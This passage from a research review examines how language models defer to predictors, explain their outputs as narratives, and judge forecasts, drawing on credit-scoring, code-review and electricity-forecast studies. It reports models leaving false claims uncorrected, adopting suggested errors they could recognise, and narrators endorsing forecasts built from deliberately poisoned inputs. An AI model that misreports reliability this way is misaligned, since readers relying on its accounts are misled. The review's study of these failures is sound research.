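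The models could have caught most of the false assurances. When the researchers asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim in a separate request, it refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. The models therefore seem to have failed mainly because they didn't verify the claims, although proving that a check is missing is probably harder than finding one that exists.

Several ways of encouraging models to check the assurances did little. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points on the first sample, but on new code the gain was only 7 points and could have been due to chance. Printing the line of code that a claim cited had no effect, even though the line contradicted the claim. Having the model reach a verdict before it saw the notes gave only about 5 points of protection against false assurances.

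Separate verification worked better. Each note was checked against the code in one request, and the request for a verdict then listed the notes that the code contradicted. On 300 unseen pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model's 6-point gain was not statistically significant. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports a similar benefit from a separate monitor, which reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs in agents with faulty tools.

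If this asymmetry carried over to credit scoring, a narrator would question a low risk score less than a high one. That is untested, and reading a loan application, unlike reading code, cannot establish whether the prediction is right.

### How much weight a prediction deserves

A model can be wrong to ignore a tool as well as wrong to follow it. The right amount of reliance depends on how accurate the source is and on what the model would have concluded without it. If q is one's own probability that an applicant will not repay, r is the accuracy of a predictor that says the same, and p is the probability after hearing the prediction, then Bayes' rule gives

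$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{r}{1-r}$$

Suppose a language model reads an application and estimates the risk of non-payment at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The predictor then classifies the applicant as someone who will not repay. It is right 75% of the time, both for people who repay and for people who don't, so its prediction multiplies the odds of non-payment by 3. The new odds are 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. The model should therefore more than double its estimate but still treat repayment as more likely. If the model had started at 30%, it should have ended at 56% and changed its answer to non-payment.

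This calculation assumes that the predictor adds independent evidence. If the model and the predictor have used the same facts about the applicant, the calculation counts those facts twice and gives the prediction too much weight.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how far models depart from such a rule. In more than ten million trials with twelve models, they recorded the probability a model gave to an answer, suggested that answer to it, and recorded the probability again. Their formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with a weight w on the model's own view:

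$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}+s$$

Here s is the push from the suggestion. An ideal reasoner has w = 1, but on arithmetic problems the nine models tested had weights between 0.20 and 0.65. The weight was lower when the suggestion came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than from a user (0.30 to 0.85). In the loan example, even with the correct push of log 3, a weight of 0.4 would raise the final estimate from 43% to 63%, and a weight of zero would raise it to 75%, which is the predictor's accuracy.

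Models also adopted a wrong number more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" it than when the user only said they believed it. The median difference was about 18 percentage points, even though the models had no evidence that anyone had used a calculator.

The models also adopted wrong answers most readily when these were mistakes they already tended to make. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer in 65% of trials, compared with 6% for other, similar wrong answers. A narrator may therefore be least likely to detect a wrong prediction when it fits a common belief about borrowers.

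Models adopted suggested errors even when they could recognise them. In logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of invalid solutions when asked to judge them. When the same solutions were presented as suggestions, all twelve models adopted at least 93% of them. Qwen3-32B rejected all the invalid solutions when judging them but adopted all of them when they were suggested.

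These were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and most of them answered with little reasoning. Gemma-4-31B reasoned more on some scientific problems, where it adopted 45% of wrong suggestions when its reasoning was shortest and 21% when it was longest. Models that reason at length may therefore defer less than these results suggest.

### When reliance is the question

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether seven newer models rely on an imperfect partner to the right degree. Each of its 324 scenarios states the rules governing the partner's reliability and the cost of each action. The model then makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner or help it improve. Because the rules are complete, the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

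GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice 99.0% of the time, and the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, 80.9%. Many of the errors were unnecessary tests of the partner, which is the opposite of overreliance. In 32 scenarios where a test was not worth the price, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for one in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Some models skipped useful tests, but less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this most, in 8 of 42 scenarios.

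Bad estimates of reliability explained only some of the models' errors. When Chu and Huang supplied the exact probabilities in a subset of scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones.

These scenarios explicitly raise the question of reliance and offer checking as an option, while a narrator's prompt normally does neither. The same model might therefore be too cautious when asked whether to trust a predictor and not cautious enough when asked to explain the predictor's output.

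### Deference or following instructions

The best evidence that an ordinary instruction can stop a model from correcting a false claim comes from Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*. They gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then as part of a routine task. One task was to summarize the speech in which Einstein accepted a Nobel Prize for relativity, but his prize was for other work. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they stood alone and 10% when they were part of a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% and 68%.

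Like some narrator prompts, the tasks included an instruction discouraging unrequested comments. They may exaggerate the problem, since the researchers had up to ten versions of the task for each claim, and the median number of attempts needed to make a model comply was between one and four. Asking for fact-checking restored only 20.5% of the missing corrections in one small model and none in another.

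*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models explicitly corrected a wrong claim more often when it appeared to come from an external source than when the identical words appeared in their own reasoning. However, one sentence vouching for the source could cancel this effect. The finding is a further reason to doubt that models simply defer to outside sources.

A narrator probably stays silent about a wrong prediction more because it is following instructions than because it defers to the predictor. That would explain why deepseek-chat could refute most false assurances when asked, and why the language models in Lungu and Trăușan-Matu's experiments sometimes commented on a wrong prediction until a new prompt told them to stop. Deference still plays some part, because models gave a tool's wrong arithmetic more credence than the same output from a user. A narrator without information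 about how often the predictor errs may also have no good reason to object.

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the source of a prediction and the instruction independently. The applications would stay the same, and some predictions would contain an error that the prompt reveals, such as an attribution table that lists savings of €400 for an applicant who has €40,000. The prompt would attribute the prediction either to a well-tested model or to an untrained clerk. It would ask the narrator either to explain the prediction or to judge whether it is right. The two explanations predict different numbers of objections:

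| Source and instruction | If the narrator defers | If it follows instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model, explain | Few | Few |
| Untrained clerk, explain | Many | Few |
| Tested model, judge | Few | Many |
| Untrained clerk, judge | Many | Many |

The test would also need to include correct predictions, because otherwise a narrator that objected to everything would seem able to spot errors. Some prompts could state how often the source had been wrong about similar applicants, to test whether the narrator lacked information. If this addition alone led a narrator that was still instructed to explain the predictions to object mainly to the wrong ones, its earlier failure to object would have been at least partly due to missing information. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on narrators.

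## Effects of narratives on language models acting as readers

Most of the experiments on deference gave language models a bare prediction, a tool's output or a suggestion. A narrative adds an argument to the prediction, which could change how readily a model accepts it. Researchers use LLM judges, which are language models that rate texts or make decisions in place of human participants, to grade the quality of narratives and to test whether narratives help a reader with a task. One research group did both with forecasts of the same household's electricity use, and the narratives did much better on the grading than on the tests.

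### High scores for quality

In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) generated 660 narratives about forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, all concerning the same three weeks. They varied the predictor, the narrator, the prompt style and the source of the attributions (SHAP, the similar method LIME, or none).

Two LLM judges, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each narrative from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance to lay readers, relevance to experts, and helpfulness. They followed a procedure called G-Eval, in which the judge works through a list of questions before scoring. The final score is an average weighted by the probability the judge gives to each number:

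$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{5} i\cdot P(i)$$

A judge that puts 70% on a score of 5 and 30% on a score of 4 therefore awards 4.7.

DeepSeek-R1's narratives scored an average of 4.66, GPT-4o's 4.29, and those of Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, 3.90. Half of DeepSeek-R1's score came from its own grading, so its lead over GPT-4o may be inflated.

The attributions made almost no difference to the narratives' average scores, which were 4.28 with SHAP values, 4.28 with LIME values and 4.24 with neither. Only relevance to experts improved significantly, by less than 0.2 points. This is strange for texts meant to explain a predictor, but the scoring rules partly account for it. The judges were told not to penalise a narrative for omitting information the narrator never received, so a narrative written without attributions could not lose marks for lacking them.

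The helpfulness score is the most relevant to a reader's decisions. Judges imagined a non-technical user and rated whether the explanation gave that user enough information to decide how close the forecast was to the true value. DeepSeek-R1's narratives scored 4.78 and GPT-4o's scored 4.28. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured the narratives' quality, not their usefulness. The obvious next step was to give the narratives to a reader and ask how close the forecast was.

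### Judging the size of an error

Most of the same researchers took that step in *Quality Without Usefulness*. They kept the best of their earlier predictors, XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its inputs were the household's consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. Over 60 test weeks, its forecasts were off by about 21 kWh on average; the household typically used about 177 kWh a week.

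GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narrative for every test week. They were prompted to help a lay user understand why the model had produced the forecast and "how much confidence can be placed in it". The same two models then acted as judges and were told to answer as someone with a limited background in statistics. They made 2,730 judgments across five experiments.

XGBoost forecast that the household would use 175.4 kWh in the week of 9 November 2009. GPT-4o's narrative correctly stated that the time of year had raised the forecast and that consumption one and six weeks earlier had lowered it. It also stated that "you can reasonably trust the prediction" and suggested a margin of 25 kWh either way. The household used 208.2 kWh, almost 33 kWh more than forecast. GPT-4o had based the margin on XGBoost's typical error and had no information about that week's error.

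In the first experiment, judges estimated whether the forecast was wrong by less than 5%, by 5–15%, by 15–30% or by more than 30%. They always saw the forecast and its inputs. In some conditions they also saw SHAP values, statistics on the predictor's past accuracy, or a narrative. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Additional information | Correct | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 3.33 |
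| SHAP values | 38.3% | 3.41 |
| Accuracy statistics | 39.2% | 3.50 |
| SHAP values and statistics | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| SHAP values, statistics and narrative | 39.2% | 3.92 |

Comparing the last two rows is the fair test of the narrative, because the narrator had seen both the SHAP values and the statistics. The researchers express the difference as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer with the narrative divided by the odds without it, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. The ratio was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 1.48, so the narrative could have moderately reduced accuracy, moderately improved it or had no effect.

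Even the small drop in accuracy is probably an artefact of counting answers with no readable confidence rating as wrong. These made up 16% of answers with the narrative and 11% of answers with the same numbers but no narrative. Among the remaining answers, accuracy was 46.5% with the narrative and 46.7% without it.

In every condition, the judges scored lower than they would have by always choosing the category for errors between 5% and 15%. The error fell in that range in 29 of the 60 weeks, so this fixed guess would have scored 48%. The prompt probably contributed to the low scores, because it included a warning not to default to a "safe" middle answer. Such results make the task a poor test of whether more information helps.

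This experiment gives little support for the claim in the paper's abstract that narratives inflate confidence. Confidence rose by almost half a point when judges received both sets of numbers, and by another 0.11 when they also received the narrative. The second increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.62). The researchers note that confidence among wrong answers rose from 3.46 with no additional information to 3.90 with the numbers and the narrative, but it had already reached 3.83 before the narrative was added.

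### Narratives about the wrong week

The second experiment provides better evidence on confidence. It repeated the task with SHAP values and accuracy statistics shown in every case, and added a placebo modelled on the copier study by Langer and colleagues. Some judgments were made with the narrative for the week being judged, some with a narrative about a different week, and some with no narrative.

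| Narrative | Correct | Confidence, GPT-4o | Confidence, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 4.00 | 3.62 |
| For this week | 47.9% | 4.00 | 3.90 |
| For another week | 45.8% | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The narratives hardly changed the readers' accuracy. Compared with no narrative, the odds ratio was 1.25 for the right narrative and 1.07 for the wrong one, and neither was close to significant. The right narrative significantly raised confidence (p = 0.002), while the effect of the wrong one was borderline (p = 0.051). The difference between these two effects was not significant (p = 0.12).

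The researchers conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever the text contains. Failing to find a difference between the right and wrong narratives is weak support for this, especially as the estimated effect of the wrong narrative was only about 60% as large as that of the right one. The separate figures for the two judges weaken the support further. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose by 0.28 with the right narrative and by 0.09 with the wrong one, so the content seems to have affected its confidence. GPT-4o's confidence did not rise with the right narrative. The averages across the two judges, 3.95 and 3.90, do not show this difference between them.

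A narrative about another week is also an odd placebo, because it describes a different forecast from the one in front of the judge and contradicts the SHAP values beside it. The empty reason in the copier study was uninformative but true. The mismatch could have lowered confidence in some answers and raised it in others, and there are signs that it did both. With the wrong narrative, 39 of 240 answers had a confidence of 3 and 15 had a confidence of 5, compared with 14 and 2 for the right narrative. Only two of the 15 most confident answers were correct. Perhaps some judges treated the mismatch as proof that the forecast was badly wrong, but the published figures are not enough to tell. A better placebo would describe in general terms how the predictor works, without mentioning any week.

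The second experiment also shows how noisy these measurements are. Judges who saw SHAP values, statistics and the right narrative scored 47.9%, compared with 39.2% in the first experiment, which used the same weeks, narratives and question. This 8.7-point gap is larger than any difference a narrative made within either experiment. Most of it comes from unreadable answers, which occurred only in the first experiment.

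### Predicting changes and learning from examples

Someone who understands a predictor should be able to say how its output would change if its inputs changed. To test this, the researchers altered the three inputs with the largest SHAP values for each week. They raised or lowered past consumption by 25%, shifted the week of the year by 13 weeks, or added two public holidays. They then ran XGBoost again, and the judges had to predict whether the new forecast was higher, lower or within 5% of the original.

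Language-model judges were right 53.3% of the time with SHAP values and accuracy statistics, and 57.9% when they also had the narrative. The odds ratio was 1.37, with an interval from 0.79 to 2.37. GPT-4o gained more than DeepSeek-R1, but neither gain was significant. A caption in the paper's appendix incorrectly describes the narratives as slightly reducing accuracy.

The researchers suggest that narratives added little because SHAP values already contain the directional information the task requires. This isn't generally true, because a SHAP value does not show how the forecast would change if the feature's value changed. In the November example, consumption in the previous week was 184.7 kWh, slightly above the household's average, yet its SHAP value was −11.8. A judge could not tell from these numbers whether raising that week's consumption by 25% would raise or lower the forecast. A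 narrative that restates the SHAP value has the same limitation.

Narratives may have helped judges recognise when they were right, although the paper is otherwise critical of them. With a narrative, 24% of answers given with a confidence of 3 were correct, compared with 71% of those given with a confidence of 5. Without one, the figures were 41% and 56%. One of the paper's tests of this pattern is significant (p = 0.019) and another is not (p = 0.095).

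Narratives might also teach a reader something about the predictor that still helps when no narrative is present. In the fourth experiment, judges studied the five preceding weeks, including the household's actual usage and the size of each error, and then estimated the error for a new week without a narrative. They were right 36.4% of the time when the five examples had no narratives and 40.5% when they did, an odds ratio of 1.86 with a very wide interval (0.75 to 4.61). The whole gain came from DeepSeek-R1, which improved from 30.9% to 40.0%, while GPT-4o fell by one point. Average confidence was 3.57 in both conditions. Consecutive test weeks shared four of their five examples, so the 55 weeks provide less evidence than 55 independent weeks would.

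### Poisoned inputs

The last experiment matters most for overreliance because it tested whether judges could recognise a forecast they should not trust. The researchers corrupted a copy of each of the 60 weeks in four steps.

They first replaced the figures for past consumption. In the colder part of the year, when the household normally used more electricity, they set the previous week's figure to about 51 kWh, a fifth below the lowest value on record. In the warmer part, they set it to about 328 kWh, a fifth above the highest. They made the figures for earlier weeks progressively smaller, with a little random noise. The data for a poisoned January week therefore showed almost no electricity use for most of the winter.

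They then ran XGBoost on these out-of-distribution inputs. A model built from decision trees still returns a forecast when a value lies outside its training data. It treats 51 kWh like the lowest values in that data.

Next they computed new SHAP values, which described the new forecast correctly. These values still summed to the difference between the forecast and the base value, so nothing in the arithmetic revealed a problem. Finally, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote new narratives from the poisoned inputs, forecasts and SHAP values, using the same prompt as before.

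The judges classified each forecast as reliable or unreliable. Their instructions defined an unreliable forecast as one whose inputs "look unusual or far from what the model was trained on". They were also told to consider whether past consumption suited the time of year. They always saw the SHAP values and accuracy statistics.

| Judge | Narrative | Normal weeks judged correctly | Poisoned weeks judged correctly |
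|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 100% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 100% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 90.0% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 96.7% | 29.2% |
| Both | No | 95.0% | 30.0% |
| Both | Yes | 98.3% | 15.0% |

Narratives reduced the detection rate for poisoned weeks from 30% to 15%. The odds of detecting one were 3.13 times as high without a narrative (p = 0.0003). This is the only effect of narratives on accuracy in the paper that is clearly distinguishable from zero.

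Almost all of the drop came from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o's detection rate had little room to fall, since it caught only three of 60 poisoned weeks without narratives and one of 120 with them. Narratives worsened detection that was already poor. Without them, the two judges together missed 70% of inputs that were deliberately absurd.

### A general shift towards "reliable"

The researchers hypothesize that this result comes from rationalization, with the narrators describing misleading attributions as if they were sensible and so making the judges less suspicious. A simpler explanation fits their data at least as well.

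Narratives also made judges more likely to call normal weeks reliable. In the statistical model, a narrative multiplied the odds of the answer "reliable" by 3.3 for normal weeks and by 3.1 for poisoned ones. The effect on normal weeks was not quite significant (p = 0.077), but the two estimates are so close that judges may have become more willing to answer "reliable" for any week.

The paper's main statistical test cannot rule out that narratives make a judge lean towards "reliable" in every case. The test compares a narrative's effect on accuracy in normal weeks with its effect in poisoned weeks, and the two effects differ (p = 0.002). But "reliable" is the correct answer for normal weeks and the wrong one for poisoned weeks, so a general lean towards "reliable" would also produce this difference, by raising accuracy in normal weeks and lowering it in poisoned weeks.

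Signal detection theory offers a way to separate a judge's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from its general leaning towards one answer. The usual measure of ability is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where H is the share of poisoned weeks that the judge calls unreliable, F is the share of normal weeks that it wrongly calls unreliable, and z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Without narratives, d′ is z(0.30) − z(0.05) = −0.52 + 1.64 = 1.12. With narratives it is z(0.15) − z(0.017) = −1.04 + 2.13 = 1.09. On this measure, the judges were as good at telling the weeks apart as before.

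For DeepSeek-R1 alone, d′ falls slightly, from 1.41 to 1.29. These figures are rough because they depend on the few normal weeks that judges called unreliable, six without narratives and four with them. A real loss of ability is possible, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate one.

A general leaning toward accepting forecasts can do just as much damage, because more bad forecasts get through. Whether this matters depends on how common bad inputs are and how much harm they do. If a false alarm and a missed warning were equally bad, then by the judges' figures narratives would improve the overall score as long as fewer than about 18% of inputs were corrupted. In most real uses a missed warning is far worse, so narratives would do more harm than good at a much lower rate of corruption.

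The cause of the leaning is also uncertain. The researchers inferred from the judges' answers that the narrators made the attributions sound sensible. That inference is likely correct, given how often narrators defend strange attributions in other studies, but the researchers could easily have checked it against the 120 texts. They did not publish any narrative about a poisoned week or count how many of the narratives mentioned something odd.

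The narrators were not asked to look for anomalies either. They were asked how much confidence the forecast deserved, so they could have raised doubts, but the prompt also gave them the predictor's average accuracy on normal weeks, which was the most convenient basis for an answer. If the narratives about poisoned weeks ended like the one about November 2009, with advice to trust the forecast, judges who had to choose between "reliable" and "unreliable" could have followed that advice without being persuaded by any of the reasons before it.

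Two more conditions would help separate these explanations. One would delete every sentence about confidence, leaving only the description of the attributions. If detection recovered, the advice in the deleted sentences was responsible. The other would pair each poisoned week with a narrative about a different, normal week, as in the placebo experiment. If detection still fell by half, the description of the misleading attributions could not be the main cause.

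The judges' confidence does not reveal the cause either. On poisoned weeks, judges were more confident when wrong than when right, which the paper calls the "diagnostic fingerprint" of rationalization. But the pattern also appeared without narratives (3.96 when wrong, 3.47 when right) and was slightly weaker with them (3.95 and 3.56). Much of the gap must come from GPT-4o, which tended to report higher confidence and was nearly always wrong about these weeks.

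### The gap between quality and usefulness

The researchers conclude from the five experiments that there is a "Quality-Usefulness Gap", meaning that narratives that score well as texts do not help a reader perform a task. The evidence that they do not help comes from the first four experiments and is weaker than the name suggests.

None of the four estimates showed a significant effect on accuracy, but that does not rule one out. The researchers also tested whether the effect was negligible, which they defined as an odds ratio between 0.84 and 1.20, or about five percentage points either way when accuracy is 40%. The test required at least 95% of the estimated probability to fall in that range, and the actual shares were 13% to 45%. A useful benefit is still possible, because three of the four estimates leaned in favour of narratives and the interval for predicting changes extended to an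 odds ratio of 2.37, which would raise a judge's accuracy from 40% to 61%.

The researchers also did not compare good narratives with bad ones, so they could not directly test whether higher quality makes narratives more useful. They used the two narrators that had scored highest in their earlier study, with a plain prompt that had scored almost as well as the best one at a seventh of the cost. Their data do allow an indirect check. DeepSeek-R1's narratives had scored half a point higher than GPT-4o's on helpfulness, a large difference on that scale. Yet the choice of narrator made no significant difference to accuracy in any of the four experiments, and GPT-4o's narratives did slightly better in the two on estimating errors. This is probably the most direct evidence in the paper that the quality scores do not predict usefulness, although the researchers report it only as a check on their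 statistics.

A more basic reservation is that judges who received a narrative for the week they were judging also received the numbers it summarised. The narrative added no information about the forecast except the narrator's general knowledge, which the judges also had. A reader who could use the numbers perfectly would therefore gain nothing from the prose. Language models can easily read a table of SHAP values, but most people in the survey by Kaur and colleagues could not interpret a chart of them at all.

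The researchers left out conditions with a narrative and no table because the narrative would still have conveyed the table's contents. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the prose. But a loan applicant usually receives the narrative in a letter without the table, so the excluded comparison matters most for the people these systems are meant to serve.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

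The judges' behaviour matters in its own right wherever a language model reads narratives, such as in a system that reviews forecasts automatically. But the results apply mainly to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are old models as of late 2026. A newer model might well notice a house that used almost no electricity all winter. It is harder to tell whether the results apply to people.

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), an early study of language models as readers, repeated an existing human study with seven language models. The task was to use explanations to predict an app's decisions. In one version the app judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, and in the other whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Some explanations stated the cause of a decision, and others stated what would have changed it. Participants rated how helpful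 each explanation was, predicted new decisions and reported their confidence.

The human study produced nine statistical outcomes, such as whether one kind of explanation led to better predictions. The two best of the seven models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, matched six of them. This is weak evidence of agreement with the human results, because if each match were a coin toss, a single model would match at least six about a quarter of the time, and the best two of seven would be expected to score higher than a typical model.

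All the models had their highest agreement scores on the prediction tasks and their lowest on the questions about confidence. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues suggest that models struggle to report how certain they are because they give the most probable answer. This is a problem for the claim that narratives inflate confidence, which depends entirely on such reports. *Quality Without Usefulness* cites the 2024 study as evidence that LLM judges are also unreliable at checking numbers, but the 2024 study's main experiments did not test this.

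The evidence has since improved. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) had 14 models that can process text and images complete adapted versions of five human studies. The studies covered improving a predictor, learning from explanations, relying on an AI's advice, deciding whether to act on a loan rejection and choosing a film. The researchers tested whether the models would put the explanations in the same order as people did, from most to least effective, though they did not expect the models to give the same answers.

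The order can survive even if every individual figure is wrong. Write μ_H for the average human result with a given explanation and μ_M = μ_H + ε for the model's, where ε is the model's error. If people do better with explanation i than with explanation j, the model is certain to preserve that order when

$$|\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j|<|\mu_H(i)-\mu_H(j)|$$

Suppose people rate two explanations 5 and 4 out of 7, and a model rates them 6.5 and 5.2. The model overrates them by 1.5 and 1.2 points. These errors differ by only 0.3, less than the one-point gap between the human ratings, so the model still ranks the explanations in the same order as people do.

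Kenny and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation averaged 0.65 and was positive overall for all 14 models. GPT-5 mini had the highest, at 0.88, and GPT-4o had 0.62. They did not test DeepSeek-R1.

Some of these correlations rest on very few comparisons. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, so a random ordering would correlate positively half the time. In the study of reliance on advice, the closest to the question of overreliance, GPT-4o scored 0.50, which means it reversed one neighbouring pair. In the study of loan rejections, the researchers checked whether models, like the people in the original study, were less willing to carry out more demanding changes. They did not compare the models with matching human ratings.

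Across 26 pairs of conditions, models standing in for people reproduced the human order more often when the human results differed widely. In a task about guessing people's professions from biographies, the models did so well unaided that advice had little room to help them, and Kenny and colleagues left that task out of their main results. In the electricity forecasts, GPT-4o was already failing on 95% of the poisoned weeks, so the narratives had little room to lower its accuracy. In the other four experiments, the narratives changed accuracy by less than five points, so small errors in how the model judges imitate people could easily have reversed the order.

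Even if language models and people rank the effects of explanations in the same order, the effects may differ in size. Even if people also miss more bad forecasts when they read narratives, there is no reason to expect their detection rate to fall from 30% to 15%. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

The researchers behind the electricity experiments suspect that people would do worse than the LLM judges, because fluent writing sways people more easily. People may indeed be more prone to unwarranted trust. But they also have more to gain from a narrative, since many of them cannot use the table it replaces. LLM judges read both with ease, so testing them cannot show which effect is larger in people.

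## Effects of narratives on people's decisions

In experiments where people make the decisions, participants typically see a case and a prediction, and some also see an explanation from a language model. Few of these experiments include every step from a predictor to attributions to a narrative. In some, the same model made the prediction and explained it, and in others the researchers chose which answers would be wrong. The results therefore don't all apply equally well to a bank that uses a language model to explain a separate credit model.

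### Agreement, recovery and accuracy

Agreement with correct predictions is the share of right predictions that a person accepts. Recovery is the share of wrong predictions that the person replaces with the right answer. If the predictor is right in a share r of cases, and A and R stand for agreement and recovery, the share of correct decisions is

$$\text{accuracy}=r\,A+(1-r)\,R$$

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications with a predictor that is right about 75 of them. The numbers in this example are invented.

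| | Prediction only | Prediction and narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 60 of 75 (80%) | 69 of 75 (92%) |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 15 of 25 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 75 |

With the narrative, the officer accepts 19 wrong predictions instead of 10, but a study that reported only accuracy would show no effect. Right predictions are three times as common as wrong ones, so accuracy falls only if the acceptance rate for wrong predictions rises by more than three percentage points for every point the rate for right ones rises. If the predictor were right nine times in ten, the threshold would be nine points.

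The loss would become visible if the predictor got worse. Suppose a fault in the bank's data reduced the predictor's accuracy to 50%, and the officer still accepted the same share of right predictions and the same share of wrong ones as before. The officer would then get 70% of decisions right without narratives and 58% with them.

In a yes-or-no decision, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gives the right answer. With four options, a person can reject a wrong prediction and still choose another wrong answer, so low recovery from wrong predictions does not always indicate overreliance.

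Agreement with a predictor can also overstate its influence, since an officer who accepts a mistaken refusal may have wanted to refuse anyway. Some researchers ask people for a decision before showing them the prediction, then let them change it. The researchers can then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to a correct prediction, and how often they keep a correct answer when the prediction is wrong.

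### Loan decisions with an explanation assistant

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used this two-stage design with 306 people. Each person judged ten loan applications, saw the predictions of a model that was right 70% of the time, and decided again.

One group saw only the predictions. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values. Two groups got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot, which for one of the groups also referred back to the factors each person had considered most important. The last group could ask questions in their own words, and an assistant built on GPT-4 selected from the five kinds of explanation and described the results in prose. The model that made the predictions was therefore separate from the one that described them, as it would be in a bank.

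| Group | Agreed with the prediction | Switched to a right prediction | Kept a right answer | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chatbot citing the person's factors | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group was less accurate than if it had always accepted the prediction. The groups differed much more in reliance. When people started with the right answer and the predictor was wrong, those who saw no explanation kept their answer more than half the time. Those with the GPT-4 assistant kept theirs about one time in nine, significantly less often than people with the dashboard.

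The GPT-4 group spent 62 minutes on the study on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard group and 22 for the group without explanations, so its members were not simply rushing. Among the groups with explanations, they were also the worst at identifying the features that mattered most to the predictor according to SHAP. He and colleagues suggest that the cause was an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works better than they do. Fatigue could also have contributed, since people who have spent an hour on ten applications may stop questioning the predictions.

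The 11% is less certain than it looks. With ten applications and a predictor that is right 70% of the time, each person saw about three wrong predictions, and the figure counts only those where the person's first answer was right. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan. Still, the drop from 57% is too large to dismiss. Much of it also appeared with the dashboard, so explanations other than prose can make people abandon right answers.

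### Narratives of varying persuasiveness

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more persuasive prose leads people to accept predictions more often. Half of the 320 participants judged whether a person in a census earned more than $108,000 a year, and the other half judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a class. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction. In each half, one group saw only these, and the others also read a neutral narrative, a persuasive one, or one in the style of propaganda.

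GPT-4o both made the predictions and explained them, giving each prediction before its reasons. It received the facts but no attribution table. Its predictions were correct in about 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the prompt.

Even the neutral narratives tended to argue for the prediction. For instance, GPT-4o predicted a high income for a 28-year-old manager who worked only 28 hours a week, and none of the narratives presented the short hours as a reason to doubt the prediction. The neutral version mentioned them and then suggested that bonuses and stock options could make up for them. The persuasive version suggested a high hourly wage, and the propaganda version called the short week "a strategic choice".

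The narratives did not significantly change accuracy, but they changed how often people followed the prediction. Neutral narratives raised this rate significantly compared with the prediction alone. The increase from persuasive narratives was borderline, and the propaganda seems to have been less effective than either. This counts against using a sober tone to avoid overreliance, because the neutral narratives had the clearest effect.

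People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But the narratives raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and Marusich and colleagues do not report a significance test for it.

The extra deference is compatible with the unchanged accuracy. If a predictor is right 70% of the time and people accept both its right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by only two points. With 80 people for each kind of narrative, the experiment could easily have missed a change of that size, so it can't rule out that the extra deference slightly improved accuracy.

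The propaganda narratives also slowed people down. The researchers started timing only after the full text had appeared, so the delay was not just the time needed to read it once. People may have reread the text to separate the facts from the rhetoric. However, response times varied widely, and this analysis was also exploratory.

About 30% of people who saw the prediction alone or a neutral narrative did better than GPT-4o, compared with 23% of those who saw either of the more persuasive kinds of narrative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Persuasiveness also had no clear effect on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

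The experiment may understate overreliance in the workplace, because participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. A loan officer waits years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never finds out whether an applicant the bank refused would have repaid.

### Images and factual questions

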